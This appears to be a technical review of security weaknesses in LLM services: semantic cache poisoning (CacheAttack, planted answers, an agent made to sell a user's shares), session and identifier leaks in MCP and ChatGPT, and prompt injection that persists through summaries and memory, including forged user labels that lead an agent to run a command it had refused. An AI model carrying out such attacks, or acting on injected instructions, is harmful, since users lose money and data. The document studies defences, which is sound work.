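Semantic caches make many mistakes even without an attacker. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) replayed real prompts with a similarity threshold of 0.90. For prompts that people had typed into a chat service, 84.2% of the hits matched a prompt with one that the benchmark classed as needing a different answer. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested GPTCache on prompts with the same structure but different details, and every hit was wrong. An exact-match cache had no hits on the same prompts.

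Operators can instead set a limit on the share of all requests that may receive a wrong stored answer. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on five collections of requests. GPTCache with a threshold of 0.97 exceeded the limit in six of the 15 combinations of limit and collection, once by a factor of ten. vCache, which learns a separate rule for each stored answer, exceeded the limit in one.

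Their own system, Surplus, stayed within the limit in all 15. It runs the model anyway for a random share φ of the requests it could have answered from the cache. If A of the stored answers in this sample are wrong, it has probably served about

A(1 − φ)/φ

other wrong answers. With φ = 5%, each error in the sample stands for 19 that reached users. Surplus becomes stricter when the estimate runs ahead of the limit.

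Keeping to a limit makes the cache less useful. With δ = 1%, Surplus could answer 25.5% of chat prompts from the cache but only 6.9% of search queries. The limit is also an average, so it doesn't protect any particular question. If 0.5% of the help desk's mail asks how to return a sofa, all of those customers could receive a fraudulent answer while the service stays within a 1% limit.

### The conflict between paraphrases and collisions

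Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, argue that the problem arises because a semantic cache must give paraphrases nearby keys. An attacker can therefore change a text a little at a time and keep the changes that bring its key closer to the target's. In a good cryptographic hash, changing one letter of the input changes the output unpredictably. This avalanche effect makes it very hard to find two texts with the same hash, because an attacker cannot tell whether a change has brought them closer.

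The researchers also prove a lower bound on wrong hits. Let h be the share of requests that match a stored answer, and g the share for which that answer would be right. The right hits cannot exceed g, so they make up at most g/h of all hits, and

Pr(wrong answer | hit) ≥ 1 − g/h.

If 60 of every 100 requests hit the cache but the cached answer suits only 45 of the 100, at least 15 of the 60 hits (25%) are wrong. The share is higher if some of those 45 requests miss the cache. If only 40 of them hit, 20 of the 60 hits are wrong, which is a third.

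The bound follows from counting and holds for any cache, but it is uninformative when h is smaller than g, as it can be for a strict cache. In the same example, a hit rate of 30% makes the right-hand side negative. The bound therefore shows that a very permissive cache must make errors. It does not show that an attacker can cause errors in a strict cache; the evidence for that comes from experiments.

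Raising the similarity threshold helps only if correct matches score higher than incorrect ones. Suppose the cache holds an answer to "Can I return a sofa within 30 days?" One customer asks whether they can return a sofa after 30 days, which needs a different answer. Another writes that their couch came last week and asks if they can send it back, which the stored answer covers. If the first message scores higher because it shares more words with the cached question, every threshold that accepts the second also accepts the first. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) reports that the scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily in practice.

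A cache can check details that similarity misses. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) adds fixed rules that a request must satisfy after it passes the similarity test. In 200 test queries, the system found 47 of the 54 correct matches and made no false ones. Similarity alone would have accepted all 146 queries that needed a new answer, although the test was much harder than ordinary traffic. The help desk could require the same product, order number and dates.

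### Planting an answer

An attacker can exploit wrong matches without access to the cache. They send a message that leads the model to write the answer they want, worded so that the message's embedding is close to that of a question other people are likely to ask. The service stores the answer, and the next person who asks that question receives it. The model's safeguards do not protect this second person, because their question never reaches the model.

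Zhang, Liu and colleagues automated this in a program called CacheAttack. It searches for suitable wording using a public embedding model in place of the service's own. It then sends the message to the service and uses response times to judge whether the target question gets a cache hit. They tested it on 50 ordinary questions, with malicious requests from a set of 4,185.

CacheAttack made the cache return the planted entry for 86.9% of the questions on GPTCache, 80.6% on an AWS service and 88.3% on an Azure service. On GPTCache, 81.1% of the replies also showed the intended malicious behaviour. A version that sent the service fewer messages, by doing most of its testing on the stand-in model, was only slightly less successful. The test used 50 questions, so the differences between the three services could easily be due to chance.

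The attack works less well the more the stand-in differs from the real embedding model. Among four public models, the hit rate was 92% to 94% when the stand-in and the real model were the same and 50% to 87% when they differed. The GPTCache test used the pair of different models with the best transfer, so its result is probably on the high side. But the attack also worked on AWS and Azure without access to their embedding models, so keeping the model secret is not enough to prevent it.

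The consequences are worse if the cache stores actions. In one demonstration, an agent that used GPTCache could place stock market orders. The attacker planted an answer containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user asked about market news, the cache returned that answer, and the agent sold the shares from the user's account. Without the attack, it had given cautious advice and placed no order. This was a single constructed case, but it shows a general fault in which the attacker chooses the action and the agent carries it out with the victim's permissions.

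Wu, Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need an elaborate search. In their simplest method, the attacker puts the target question in the same message as a request for the false answer, because a message that contains a question is naturally similar to it. Depending on the wording of the request, this succeeded in 76% to 87% of attempts on AWS, 77% to 93% on Alibaba's service and 85% to 91% on Azure, with 500 attempts for each combination of wording and service.

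One planted answer can also reach people who phrase the question differently. The researchers planted false answers to 20 questions in GPTCache and wrote 20 paraphrases of each question, and 95.7% of the paraphrases returned the false answer. When they optimised the attack for the exact wording of the question, the rate fell to 70.0%.

A cache returns the closest match, so the attacker's entry has to match the target question more closely than any genuine entry does. The attack succeeded less often when the cache already held questions very similar to the target. Entries also expire, after ten seconds by default in Alibaba's service, so the attacker has to keep sending the message. But if the question is common, the attacker's entry can affect many people even in a short time.

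Wu, Ying and colleagues tested a situation close to the help desk's. They filled GPTCache with messages that steered customers towards a competitor when they wanted to cancel a subscription. On average, 66% of 100 realistic cancellation requests hit a poisoned entry. Generating 500 such messages cost about $0.75.

An answer that a fraudster plants in a response cache can reach everyone who asks a similar question until the entry expires, whereas in batch prompting the fraudster reaches only the customers whose messages are in the same prompt.

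### Salts and filters

A salt protects a semantic cache much less than it protects a prefix cache. Zhang, Liu and colleagues added one secret string to every text before computing its embedding, to make an attacker's stand-in model less accurate. The best arrangement lowered CacheAttack's hit rate by 21.0 percentage points, but the rate stayed above 60%. Embedding models are meant to give similar texts similar embeddings, so two similar texts usually stay close together when the same short string is added to both. The string was also the same for all users, so it did not separate one user's cache entries from another's.

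Perplexity screening looks for unnatural text by measuring how poorly a language model predicts it. Strings of unrelated words score high, and the service can refuse to store an answer if the message that prompted it scores above a limit. But CacheAttack's search already favours fluent wording, and many poisoning messages are ordinary sentences. To catch almost every attack in Wu, Wang and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter had to flag so many innocent messages that, on average, only 22% of flagged messages were attacks.

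Checking whether the stored answer was a natural reply to the new question gave better results. This caught 81% to 100% of the poisoned answers, and 82% to 93% of the answers it flagged were poisoned. The check works well for facts, but it can miss a poisoned recommendation, because an obscure brand can be a natural reply to a question about the best product. When Liang and colleagues tested a check of this kind against optimised attacks, 41% to 72% of the successfully planted answers still got through.

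A service can also have another language model review each match. In Wu, Ying and colleagues' cancellation test, a small model reduced the hit rate of poisoned entries from 66% to 27%, and GPTCache has since added this kind of filter as an option. The review delays the start of a cached answer by about 0.2 to 3 seconds, which reduces the benefit of caching.

### LaCache's second check

LaCache, a system Liang and colleagues published in August 2026, checks the answer as well as the question. An attacker fully controls the wording of their own message but only indirectly controls the model's reply. LaCache first compares the new question with a stored one, as usual. If they match, the model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer. LaCache returns the stored answer only if its first 20 tokens are similar to these. Otherwise the model finishes the fresh answer.

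The researchers prove that this works under two assumptions. Let f(x) be the right answer to the victim's question, f(x*) the planted answer, and d the distance between two texts' embeddings. Let δ be a distance beyond which two texts hardly ever count as a match. The first assumption is that the full answers are far apart:

d(f(x*), f(x)) > δ/C,

where C is a constant between 0 and 1. The second is that the first k tokens, written fₖ, preserve enough of that distance:

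d(fₖ(x*), fₖ(x)) > εⁿ⁻ᵏ · d(f(x*), f(x)),

where n is the length of the shorter answer and ε is another constant between 0 and 1. If k is large enough for εⁿ⁻ᵏ to exceed C, the two inequalities together give

d(fₖ(x*), fₖ(x)) > δ.

The second check then detects the attack with probability at least 1 − p, where p is the largest chance that two texts more than δ apart count as a match. The researchers measured p as zero.

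The proof is correct, but most of the result comes from its assumptions. Together they require the planted answer's opening to differ clearly from the right answer's, which is the difference the check is designed to detect. The theorem doesn't cover a planted answer whose opening resembles the right one.

LaCache did very well against attacks that replace the whole answer. With the main pair of models, it reduced the share of successfully planted answers that the cache returned from 80% to zero for CacheAttack's method, and from 95% to 1% for a poisoning attack that tells the model to ignore the question. The share was still 14% for a version of the poisoning attack that gives the model false background information. LaCache accepted 93% of legitimate paraphrases.

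The second check takes 68.6 milliseconds in an optimised version. In the researchers' calculations, LaCache kept 73% to 97% of the savings of an unprotected cache. The savings depend on long answers. If every answer had only 32 tokens and 10% of requests matched, LaCache would cost slightly more than no cache.

### A false figure and a closing link

The first assumption fails if a false answer differs from the right one in a single detail. Liang and colleagues give two examples of false answers, that Sydney is the capital of Australia and that water boils at 80 degrees Celsius at sea level. These scored 0.824 and 0.827 for similarity to the right answers, above LaCache's answer threshold of 0.70. The questions also scored well above their threshold of 0.80, so both false answers would pass both checks. Correct paraphrases scored higher than the false answers, but a threshold of 0.83 would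 also reject more than a tenth of legitimate matches.

At the help desk, the wrong detail could be a return deadline or one digit of a bank account number. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover subtle misinformation. They consider it harder to plant and of limited value to an attacker, but that is hard to accept for a bank account number.

A link at the end of an otherwise correct answer breaks the second assumption. The two answers can have the same first 20 tokens, so the distance between their openings is zero whatever comes later. Liang and colleagues tested this kind of attack by having the model write the normal answer before the malicious text. In the most effective version, the malicious text began around token 43. About 15% of 200 attempts passed both checks, or 17% when the researchers also optimised the wording for the embedding model.

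They inspected the 34 successes in the optimised test and judged that none was a plausible replacement for the right answer. In 29 of them, the model gave the full correct answer before the malicious text, which often contradicted it. But a fraudulent link can deceive a user without replacing or contradicting the answer. If a correct delivery date is followed by a link to "pay the outstanding delivery fee", the correct date makes the link more convincing.

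Checking more tokens would catch some of these attacks, but to catch a link in the last line, the model would have to write the whole answer again, and the cache would save no work. The help desk could stop most malicious links with less computation by allowing only links to its clients' own websites. This would not catch a wrong deadline or account number.

### Looking for the text the attacker added

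Zhang, Yao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CacheAttack, compared several defences and proposed a new one. They note that a poisoned message usually contains a version of the target question plus extra text that produces the false answer. Their method deletes parts of the stored message k and compares each shortened version s with the new question q. The Deletion Gain is

DG(k, q) = maxₛ cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q)).

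Suppose the stored message contains a question about when a sofa will arrive, followed by a demand for a payment link. A new customer asks only about the sofa. Deleting the demand makes the stored message more similar to the new question, so the gain is positive. Deleting part of an honest paraphrase usually makes it less similar to the question.

Harmless additions such as "please answer briefly" also produce a gain, so a second test checks whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer, for example by looking for its words there. The cache rejects the match only if both tests flag it.

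The table shows how often each attack succeeded from start to finish, with about 800 attempts per column. The researchers aimed to set every defence to reject 5% of legitimate matches. "Fluent attack" is their new attack, which inserts a false answer into a natural question of normal length.

| Defence | Fluent attack | Wu, Wang and colleagues' attack | CacheAttack's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 80.2% | 91.6% |
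| Higher similarity threshold | 22.0% | 48.6% | 4.1% |
| Perplexity | 27.8% | 78.8% | 53.1% |
| Salt | 18.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| LaCache | 5.6% | 44.9% | 0% |
| Language model as judge | 6.4% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Deletion Gain and answer test | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

The salt was much more effective here than in the original CacheAttack study. The stricter setting probably explains most of the difference, because a higher threshold alone reduced that attack's success to 4.1%. LaCache stopped CacheAttack completely but let through more than half of the successful attacks in the middle column, which add a false answer to a genuine question. The judge took 4.4 seconds per match, while the new method took about 0.02 milliseconds because it computes the embeddings of the shortened versions in advance.

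The new method has the best results overall, but its designers ran the comparison and wrote one of the three attacks. When they optimised an attack against it, 8.7% of attempts succeeded. The method assumes that the stored message contains everything the attacker wrote. If the help desk's prompt includes earlier messages but the cache stores only the latest one, the attacker can put the demand in an earlier message, where the deletion test will not find it. The method also cannot help with "What is my balance?", because the two customers' messages are identical and neither contains anything suspicious.

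### Who may share a stored answer

Giving each user a separate cache solves both problems. A user's requests can match only entries that the same user created, so nobody can plant an answer for somebody else or receive another person's balance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe this as a direct remedy, but it produces fewer matches, so the operator has to run the model more often and store many near-identical answers.

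If the help desk keeps a separate cache for each client firm, the travel agency's answers won't reach the furniture shop's customers. But one of the shop's customers could still plant an answer in the shop's cache, and the shop's other customers could then receive it.

The help desk could instead control who writes to the shared cache. Employees would approve general answers on topics such as delivery areas and return periods. Customers' messages could retrieve these answers but never add to them, and any answer that used a customer's records would be stored only in that customer's own cache or not at all. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* describes a similar arrangement in which a language model approves matches in the background, so customers do not wait for the check. Either the model or an employee could approve a wrong answer. A customer might also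 receive an approved answer to a slightly different question, such as the return period for mattresses instead of sofas. But a fraudster could no longer place a link in the shared cache just by writing to the help desk.

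## Conversation identifiers and stored session state

A service can mix up two customers by loading the wrong stored conversation, even if it never shares prompts or cached answers between them. The model then answers using the other customer's history and has no reliable way to detect the error.

### From a short request to a full prompt

Suppose a sofa buyer has been chatting with the help desk and now types, "Can I still cancel it?" The browser sends those words, a login token and a conversation identifier, a string that tells the server which stored conversation to continue. The server then does the following:

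1. It verifies the login token and so learns which customer sent the request.
2. It uses the identifier to look up the session state, such as earlier messages, summaries and results from tools.
3. It works out which tools the model may use, and with what permissions.
4. It puts the instructions, the history and the new message into one prompt and calls the model.
5. It carries out any permitted action the model requests, sends the reply, and adds the new message and the reply to the stored history.

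If H(c) is the history stored under identifier c, the prompt is P‖H(c)‖q. After the reply r, the server stores H(c)‖q‖r. Someone who gets the server to use another customer's identifier may therefore be able to read that customer's history by asking about earlier messages, and to add messages that affect later answers.

Either the operator or the model's provider can keep the history. With Anthropic's Messages API, the help desk sends the full history with every call, so it keeps H(c) in its own database. With OpenAI's conversation objects, OpenAI keeps the history and the help desk sends the conversation's identifier. As with prefix caching, the provider sees all the help desk's customers as one account. It cannot tell when the help desk has sent the sofa buyer's identifier with a traveller's message, so the help desk has to check that each identifier belongs to the customer who sent the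 message.

### Why an identifier is not a credential

An identifier names a conversation, while a credential, such as a password or login token, proves who is making the request. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) is a proposal for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data on other servers. It compares identifiers to those of Google Docs. A document's identifier is part of its web address and ends up in browser histories, but Google uses an access list to decide who may open the document.

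It is easy to make an identifier that nobody can guess. Alexander recommends at least 128 random bits where the identifier is the only protection. If N conversations are active and an attacker makes G guesses, the chance of finding one is about

GN/2¹²⁸.

With a million active conversations and a billion guesses per second for a year, this is about 10⁻¹⁶.

But an attacker may not need to guess an identifier. Alexander expects identifiers to end up in chat logs, copied text, the prompts of other agents and perhaps other users' screens. Randomness also gives no protection when the operator's software attaches the wrong customer's identifier to a request. The server therefore has to check who owns a conversation every time a request includes its identifier, not just when the conversation starts, because any later request could carry a different identifier.

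Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* suggests a simple way to do this. The server stores each piece of state under a combination of user and identifier, and takes the user's identity from the verified login token, never from anything the client supplies. If a traveller presents the sofa buyer's identifier, the server looks for a record under the traveller's name and finds none. The lookup itself compares the owner with the sender, so developers cannot forget to do it.

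This also stops the reverse attack, in which a fraudster tries to make a customer continue the fraudster's conversation so that the customer's address and order details are stored where the fraudster can read them. The lookup fails because the customer doesn't own that conversation.

Visitors who chat without logging in have no credential to check. Anyone who obtains their conversation identifier can use it until it expires, so Alexander advises limiting its lifetime. The help desk should also keep account records out of these conversations.

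### A guessable identifier

Suppose the help desk numbers its conversations in order, and the sofa buyer's is 48213. The buyer changes the number to 48212 in the browser's request. If the server checks that the buyer is logged in but not that the conversation belongs to them, it returns the previous customer's conversation, and a short program could collect thousands more. If the server also accepts new messages under the changed number, the buyer could request a refund in someone else's conversation.

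A fault in Meta's AI chatbot let users read other users' prompts and answers. *Meta fixes bug that could leak users' AI prompts and generated content* (Dissent, 2025) quotes TechCrunch's interview with Sandeep Hodkasia, the security researcher who reported the fault to Meta on 26 December 2024. Users could edit their earlier prompts, and Meta's server gave each prompt and its answer a number. Hodkasia found that changing the number in the request made the server return another user's prompt and answer. The numbers were easy to guess, according to it-daily's *External entries were visible*. Hodkasia said that Meta fixed the fault on 24 January 2025, paid a reward of $10,000 and found no evidence of malicious use. These accounts don't describe anyone changing another user's prompts or answers.

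A guessable identifier can also let an attacker write to a session without being able to read it. In earlier versions of MCP, a server could give each client a session identifier to distinguish its requests from those of other clients. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes a fault in oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP to a web application framework. The software used each session's memory address as its identifier. Computers often reuse a memory address once it is free, so an attacker could open and close many sessions, record their identifiers and wait for the server to give one to another user.

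The attacker could then send requests under that identifier, and the server delivered the responses to the victim. In JFrog's demonstration, a user asked Claude to find a software package for image processing. Claude recommended a package that the attacker had chosen, and the genuine response never appeared. Client programs normally accept only responses with an expected number, but many choose these numbers by counting upwards, so an attacker can try low numbers until one matches.

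The attacker never saw the victim's responses, so GCVE's *CVE-2025-6515* (2025) rates the effect on integrity as high and the effect on confidentiality as none. The attack worked over only one of the software's two types of connection and required network access to the server. Random identifiers would have prevented this attack, but an attacker could still have used an identifier that had leaked.

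### A valid identifier from the wrong user

A customer might send a friend a link to a help desk chat to show how slow the replies are. The friend has an account too, so the server receives a valid login and a valid conversation identifier. If the server doesn't check that the conversation belongs to that account, the friend can read the conversation and continue it as the customer.

The official Python software development kit (SDK) for MCP saves programmers from having to implement the protocol themselves. GitLab's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) explains that the SDK matched each request to a session by the session identifier alone, without checking that the requester had started that session. Anyone who learned an identifier could therefore send messages in that session, whichever login token they used.

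The maintainers fixed the fault in version 1.27.2, and the public notice appeared in July 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) rates the fault's severity at 7.1 out of 10, with a high impact on both reading and writing. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33946* (2026), made public in March, describes a similar fault in the Ruby SDK, where someone with a victim's session identifier could take over the stream of data from the server and read everything in it.

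Faults in these SDKs can affect many services. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that they have more than 400 million combined downloads a month. But many MCP servers store little data under a session identifier. Alexander reports a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers, in which a language model classified the code. In 90.0% of them, the server's own code never referred to the identifier, and only 2.5% used it to store application data. An attacker who hijacked a session on most of these servers would find no stored application data, such as a shopping cart or case file, but might still intercept responses as the server sends them.

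### One identifier for several customers

A programmer at the help desk might create one conversation when the program starts and use it for every mail, or use the furniture shop's client number as the conversation identifier. Each customer's message then follows the history of all earlier customers in the prompt, much like batch prompting spread over a day. Even if nobody attacks the system or knows an identifier, each answer can draw on every earlier customer's mail (reading), and each message can influence every later answer (writing).

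An ownership check does not catch this if the stored owner is the furniture shop or the help desk, because every request comes from that owner. The stored owner has to be the individual customer. The server should set the owner when it creates the conversation and refuse messages from anyone else.

This mistake was easy to make with MCP's former sessions, because the protocol did not define when a session should start or end. According to Alexander, ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, most desktop programs started one at launch, and web applications usually started one each time the page loaded. A developer who assumed that each session was one conversation could therefore mix the state of every conversation in a desktop program. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, warns that two conversations could share state this way, and that instructions in one could influence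 the other.

A person who uses a desktop program for private matters may own every conversation in it. A clerk at a furniture shop who keeps a conversation open for each customer has one login but many trust contexts. If the program started only one session at launch, all the customers' conversations would share it.

### A connection or worker with somebody else's data

Servers use worker processes that handle one request after another. Suppose a worker keeps the sofa buyer's history in memory and fails to replace it when the next request arrives, from a traveller. The traveller's prompt then contains the buyer's history, even though the traveller sent the right identifier and passed the ownership check. The model's reply can reveal the buyer's messages to the traveller, and if the worker saves the mixed history under either customer's record, that record will also contain the other customer's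 messages.

In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces it to the library that connected the company's servers to Redis, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. The servers shared a pool of connections to Redis, and each connection worked like two queues, one for requests and one for responses. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, the response stayed in the queue. The next request on that connection, perhaps for a different user, could receive it.

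This usually caused an error, because the leftover data was the wrong type. If the type matched, the server accepted the data as valid. The fault became serious at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when a change to OpenAI's server caused a sharp increase in cancelled requests.

Besides conversation titles, some users may have seen the first message of another person's new conversation. The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The details included names, email addresses, payment addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but never full card numbers. OpenAI believes very few people's details reached someone else. It describes users reading other people's data but reports no changes to that data.

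The server requested the right record and received the wrong one, so checking the owner before the lookup would not have helped. OpenAI therefore added a check that the data returned by Redis belongs to the user who made the request. The help desk could do the same by storing the customer's identity in each record and comparing it with the login after every lookup.

A related fault in the MCP software for TypeScript became public in February 2026. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536* explains that some servers used a single transport, the object that handles communication with a client, for several clients. Each client numbered its requests sequentially, so two clients often used the same number. The transport matched responses to connections by these numbers, so it could send one client's response to another. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) rates the effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity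 as low. The fault was most common in servers that kept no sessions, so removing stored sessions does not by itself stop responses from reaching the wrong client.

The cause of another leak between tenants is not public. Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a fault that could have shown one organisation's data to users at another. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's notice to customers, which limits the exposure to projects, teams, tasks and other objects within the MCP user's permissions. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the exposed data could have included discussions and uploaded files. There was no sign that anyone had exploited the fault.

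SANS (2025) reports that Asana kept the server offline from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection to it. Lyons notes in The Register that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error. A missing ownership check, a shared identifier or leftover data could each have produced the same result. Asana described a risk that people could see data, and the published accounts do not mention any changes to the data.

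### The current MCP rules

The version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) published on 28 July 2026 removed sessions, along with the session identifier that clients used to send (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026).

Previously, an MCP client first exchanged messages with the server, which could then issue a session identifier that the client had to include in every later request. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* explains that this tied the client to the machine that held its session in memory. Now each request contains everything the protocol itself needs, and any of an operator's machines can handle it.

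A server can still keep information between requests, but it must give that information an explicit identifier, or handle. For example, if the help desk's model opens a refund case, the server returns a case handle, and the model includes it in later calls about that case. Alexander argues that a handle is clearer than a session because it refers to one thing and doesn't depend on when a client program starts or ends a session. The handle also stays in the conversation's history, so the customer can resume the case the next day on another device.

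The disadvantage is that more people and programs can see the handle, and the model has to copy it correctly. Alexander says current models do this reliably. If the model gets a digit wrong, a random handle will almost certainly match nothing, while a sequential one may belong to another customer.

Text in the prompt could also cause the model to use a different handle. The ownership check stops this only if it uses the customer's verified identity. As in *The Stochastic Deputy*, the check fails if the server that stores refund cases receives only the help desk's own login, which is authorized to access every case. The program that calls the server has to pass on the customer's identity, and the model must not be able to choose or change it.

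The protocol cannot enforce this, because it treats a handle as ordinary text. Under its security guidance, servers with access control must verify every incoming request and must not accept possession of a handle as proof of identity. They must also reject login tokens meant for another service. The guidance recommends but does not require random handles and binding each handle to a user. Akamai, which sells security services, concludes that the new version removes session hijacking at the protocol level but leaves developers to build the boundary themselves.

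The change also removed the command that listed a client's tasks, which are jobs that continue after the first response. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) explains that, without sessions, servers could not safely limit the list to that client's tasks. A server that cannot tell its users apart might have included everyone's tasks.

Older faults can persist because SDKs that support several versions of the protocol keep the session code for earlier ones. A client that supports both the old and new protocols will use the old one with a server that has not upgraded. The help desk would have to update its SDKs and find out which version each connection uses.

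### When rights change during a conversation

An ownership check can pass even when the owner should no longer see everything in the conversation. Suppose a manager at the furniture shop asks the assistant about a disputed refund, and the assistant reads a confidential file on the customer. The next day the manager moves to a job without access to such files, then reopens the conversation and asks what else the file contained. The check passes because the login and identifier are valid and the owner hasn't changed, but the manager is no longer allowed to see the answer.

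The server can prevent new access by looking up the person's permissions for every request instead of storing them with the conversation. MCP supports this because each request carries its own credentials. A server may show different tools to different people, and the list can change with their rights. But clients may cache the list for a period the server sets, so a tool can remain visible after someone loses the right to use it. The server therefore still has to check permission when the model calls the tool.

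The confidential file is already in the history, however, and checking tool calls does not remove it. Let need(x) be the set of rights required to see a stored item x, and R(u, t) the rights that user u has at time t. When the server builds the prompt, it should include x only if

need(x) ⊆ R(u, t).

For the former manager, the server would leave out the file and every earlier answer that drew on it. They may remember what they read, but the assistant often retrieves more than it shows, and this rule protects the material they never saw.

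The rule is harder to apply to summaries. A summary of 30 messages may contain something from each of them, so reading it requires every right that any of them required. If one message drew on the confidential file, the former manager loses access to the whole summary. The server can write a new one from the remaining messages if it still has the originals. Starting a new conversation whenever someone loses a right is simpler. This discards useful context, but the operator does not have to label every stored item correctly.

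Actions that take time need another check. If the manager approved a refund on Monday, lost the right to approve refunds on Tuesday, and the payment is due on Wednesday, the shop has to decide whether Monday's approval still counts. For most shops it probably should, since the manager had the right to give it. A refund that the model had only proposed by Tuesday needs a fresh approval. The stored state therefore has to record who approved the refund and when, not just that the conversation has "manager permissions".

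Gaining permissions can also cause problems. If an employee takes over a customer's chat and the server applies the employee's permissions to the whole conversation, the customer's earlier messages can influence actions that only an employee may take. This can happen even when the server has matched the person to the correct conversation.

### When agents continue one another's sessions

One agent often starts work that another finishes. Alexander describes an agent that sends several subagents to research products for one order. The subagents should all add to the same shopping cart, but each needs its own web browser so that they don't interfere with each other's pages. If the cart and browser are both tied to a session, the subagents must share both or neither. With handles, the main agent can create one cart and give its handle to every subagent, while each subagent creates its own browser.

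The help desk can use the same method to pass work from the model call that sorts mail to the one that drafts answers. Suppose each is an agent with its own stored history. If the drafting agent receives only the handle for the sofa buyer's case, it can fetch only that case. If it continues the sorting agent's session instead, it receives all the mail that agent has read that day, from both firms.

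Binding a handle to a user does not restrict which of that user's agents can use it. The main agent and its subagents may share the user's login, so a subagent that only needs to read product pages could also pay for the cart if it learned the handle. The server needs a narrower permission for each agent, specifying the cart, the allowed operations and an expiry time. The main agent should not be able to grant rights that its user lacks.

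Alexander mentions that one person could pass a cart's handle to a colleague, but the security guidance recommends that servers reject a handle from anyone except the user it is bound to. Storing state under both the user and the identifier makes sharing impossible, because the server would look under the colleague's name and find nothing. To allow sharing, a service needs an access list for each item, as in Google Docs. The owner would then add the colleague to the list, and the handle alone would still give no access.

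MCP does not yet fully address agent identity or messages between agents, which *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists among the priorities for future versions. For now, a server that receives one person's login from five agents may be unable to tell which agent sent a request, unless the operator gives each agent its own credential.

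## How an injected instruction persists through history, summaries and memory

A hostile instruction can also spread through a conversation with the correct identifier and owner. Suppose a clerk at the furniture shop uses the help desk's assistant to handle bills from a courier firm. On Monday the clerk asks the assistant to read the day's mail. In one letter, a fraudster posing as the courier asks the shop to pay all future bills into a new account. The ownership check passes because the clerk may read the letter and continue the conversation.

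*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) gives three conditions for an attack to outlast its session. Its influence must persist in stored state, enter the prompt of a later session and change what the model does there. The original wording need not survive. Each time software copies the attacker's request somewhere new, the request can appear to come from someone with more authority.

### In the history

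The assistant fetches the letter with a tool, so the letter enters the history as a tool result, with the sender's address beside it. Every call includes the full history, so the server sends the letter again with Tuesday's question about a late sofa and Wednesday's question about a refund.

A model that ignores the fraudster's request on Monday may therefore follow it on Wednesday. If the model had an independent 2% chance of following the request on each call, the chance that it would do so at least once in 30 calls would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Real calls are not independent, because the model also sees its earlier responses.

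The assistant's replies can give the request more authority. If the assistant tells the clerk that the courier has a new account, that sentence enters the history as the assistant's own statement. Later prompts then contain the claim twice, and the assistant's version lacks the sender's address.

### In a summary

When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, many programs compact it by having a model write a summary that replaces the history. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction that OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses for this. The instruction covers progress, decisions, user preferences, next steps and critical data, but not the source of each item. A summary of the clerk's week could list the new account under preferences, as if the clerk had chosen it.

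In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested how nine open-source coding agents summarize their conversation history. Five of them join all messages into one string and mark each speaker with a plain text label, but don't check whether a file or web page contains the same label. An attacker can use that label to write a line that looks like the user's, and an accurate summary will record it as the user's instruction.

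In 15 trials per agent, summaries from five agents attributed a forged approval to the user 87% to 100% of the time. The rate was zero for the four agents that keep each message's role in a separate field. In a related test of pi, one of the five, the attack succeeded in 87% of trials with the role label and 6% without it.

Dabirsiaghi also ran the whole attack on pi with GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent read a setup guide from the attacker's website and refused to run its installation command. After a summary, a scripted user asked what to do next, and the agent ran the command in three of six runs. It never did so after the summary in five runs without the forged line. This difference would arise by chance about one time in eight, so it is weak evidence on its own. The summaries make it more convincing that the forged line had an effect, since one listed the agent's own security objections and then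 added that the user had now approved the command.

Further summaries did not remove the false claim. In 54 sequences of five successive summaries, the claim appeared in the last summary whenever it appeared in the first.

### In long-term memory

Many assistants also have a long-term memory that stores facts, preferences and procedures for later conversations. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways for text to enter it: a direct command to remember something, a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful, a summary, and a procedure that the agent writes after completing a task.

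In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether memories preserve the limits on their source's authority. They wrote 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user made it, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise its later use, such as a third party's report. They combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

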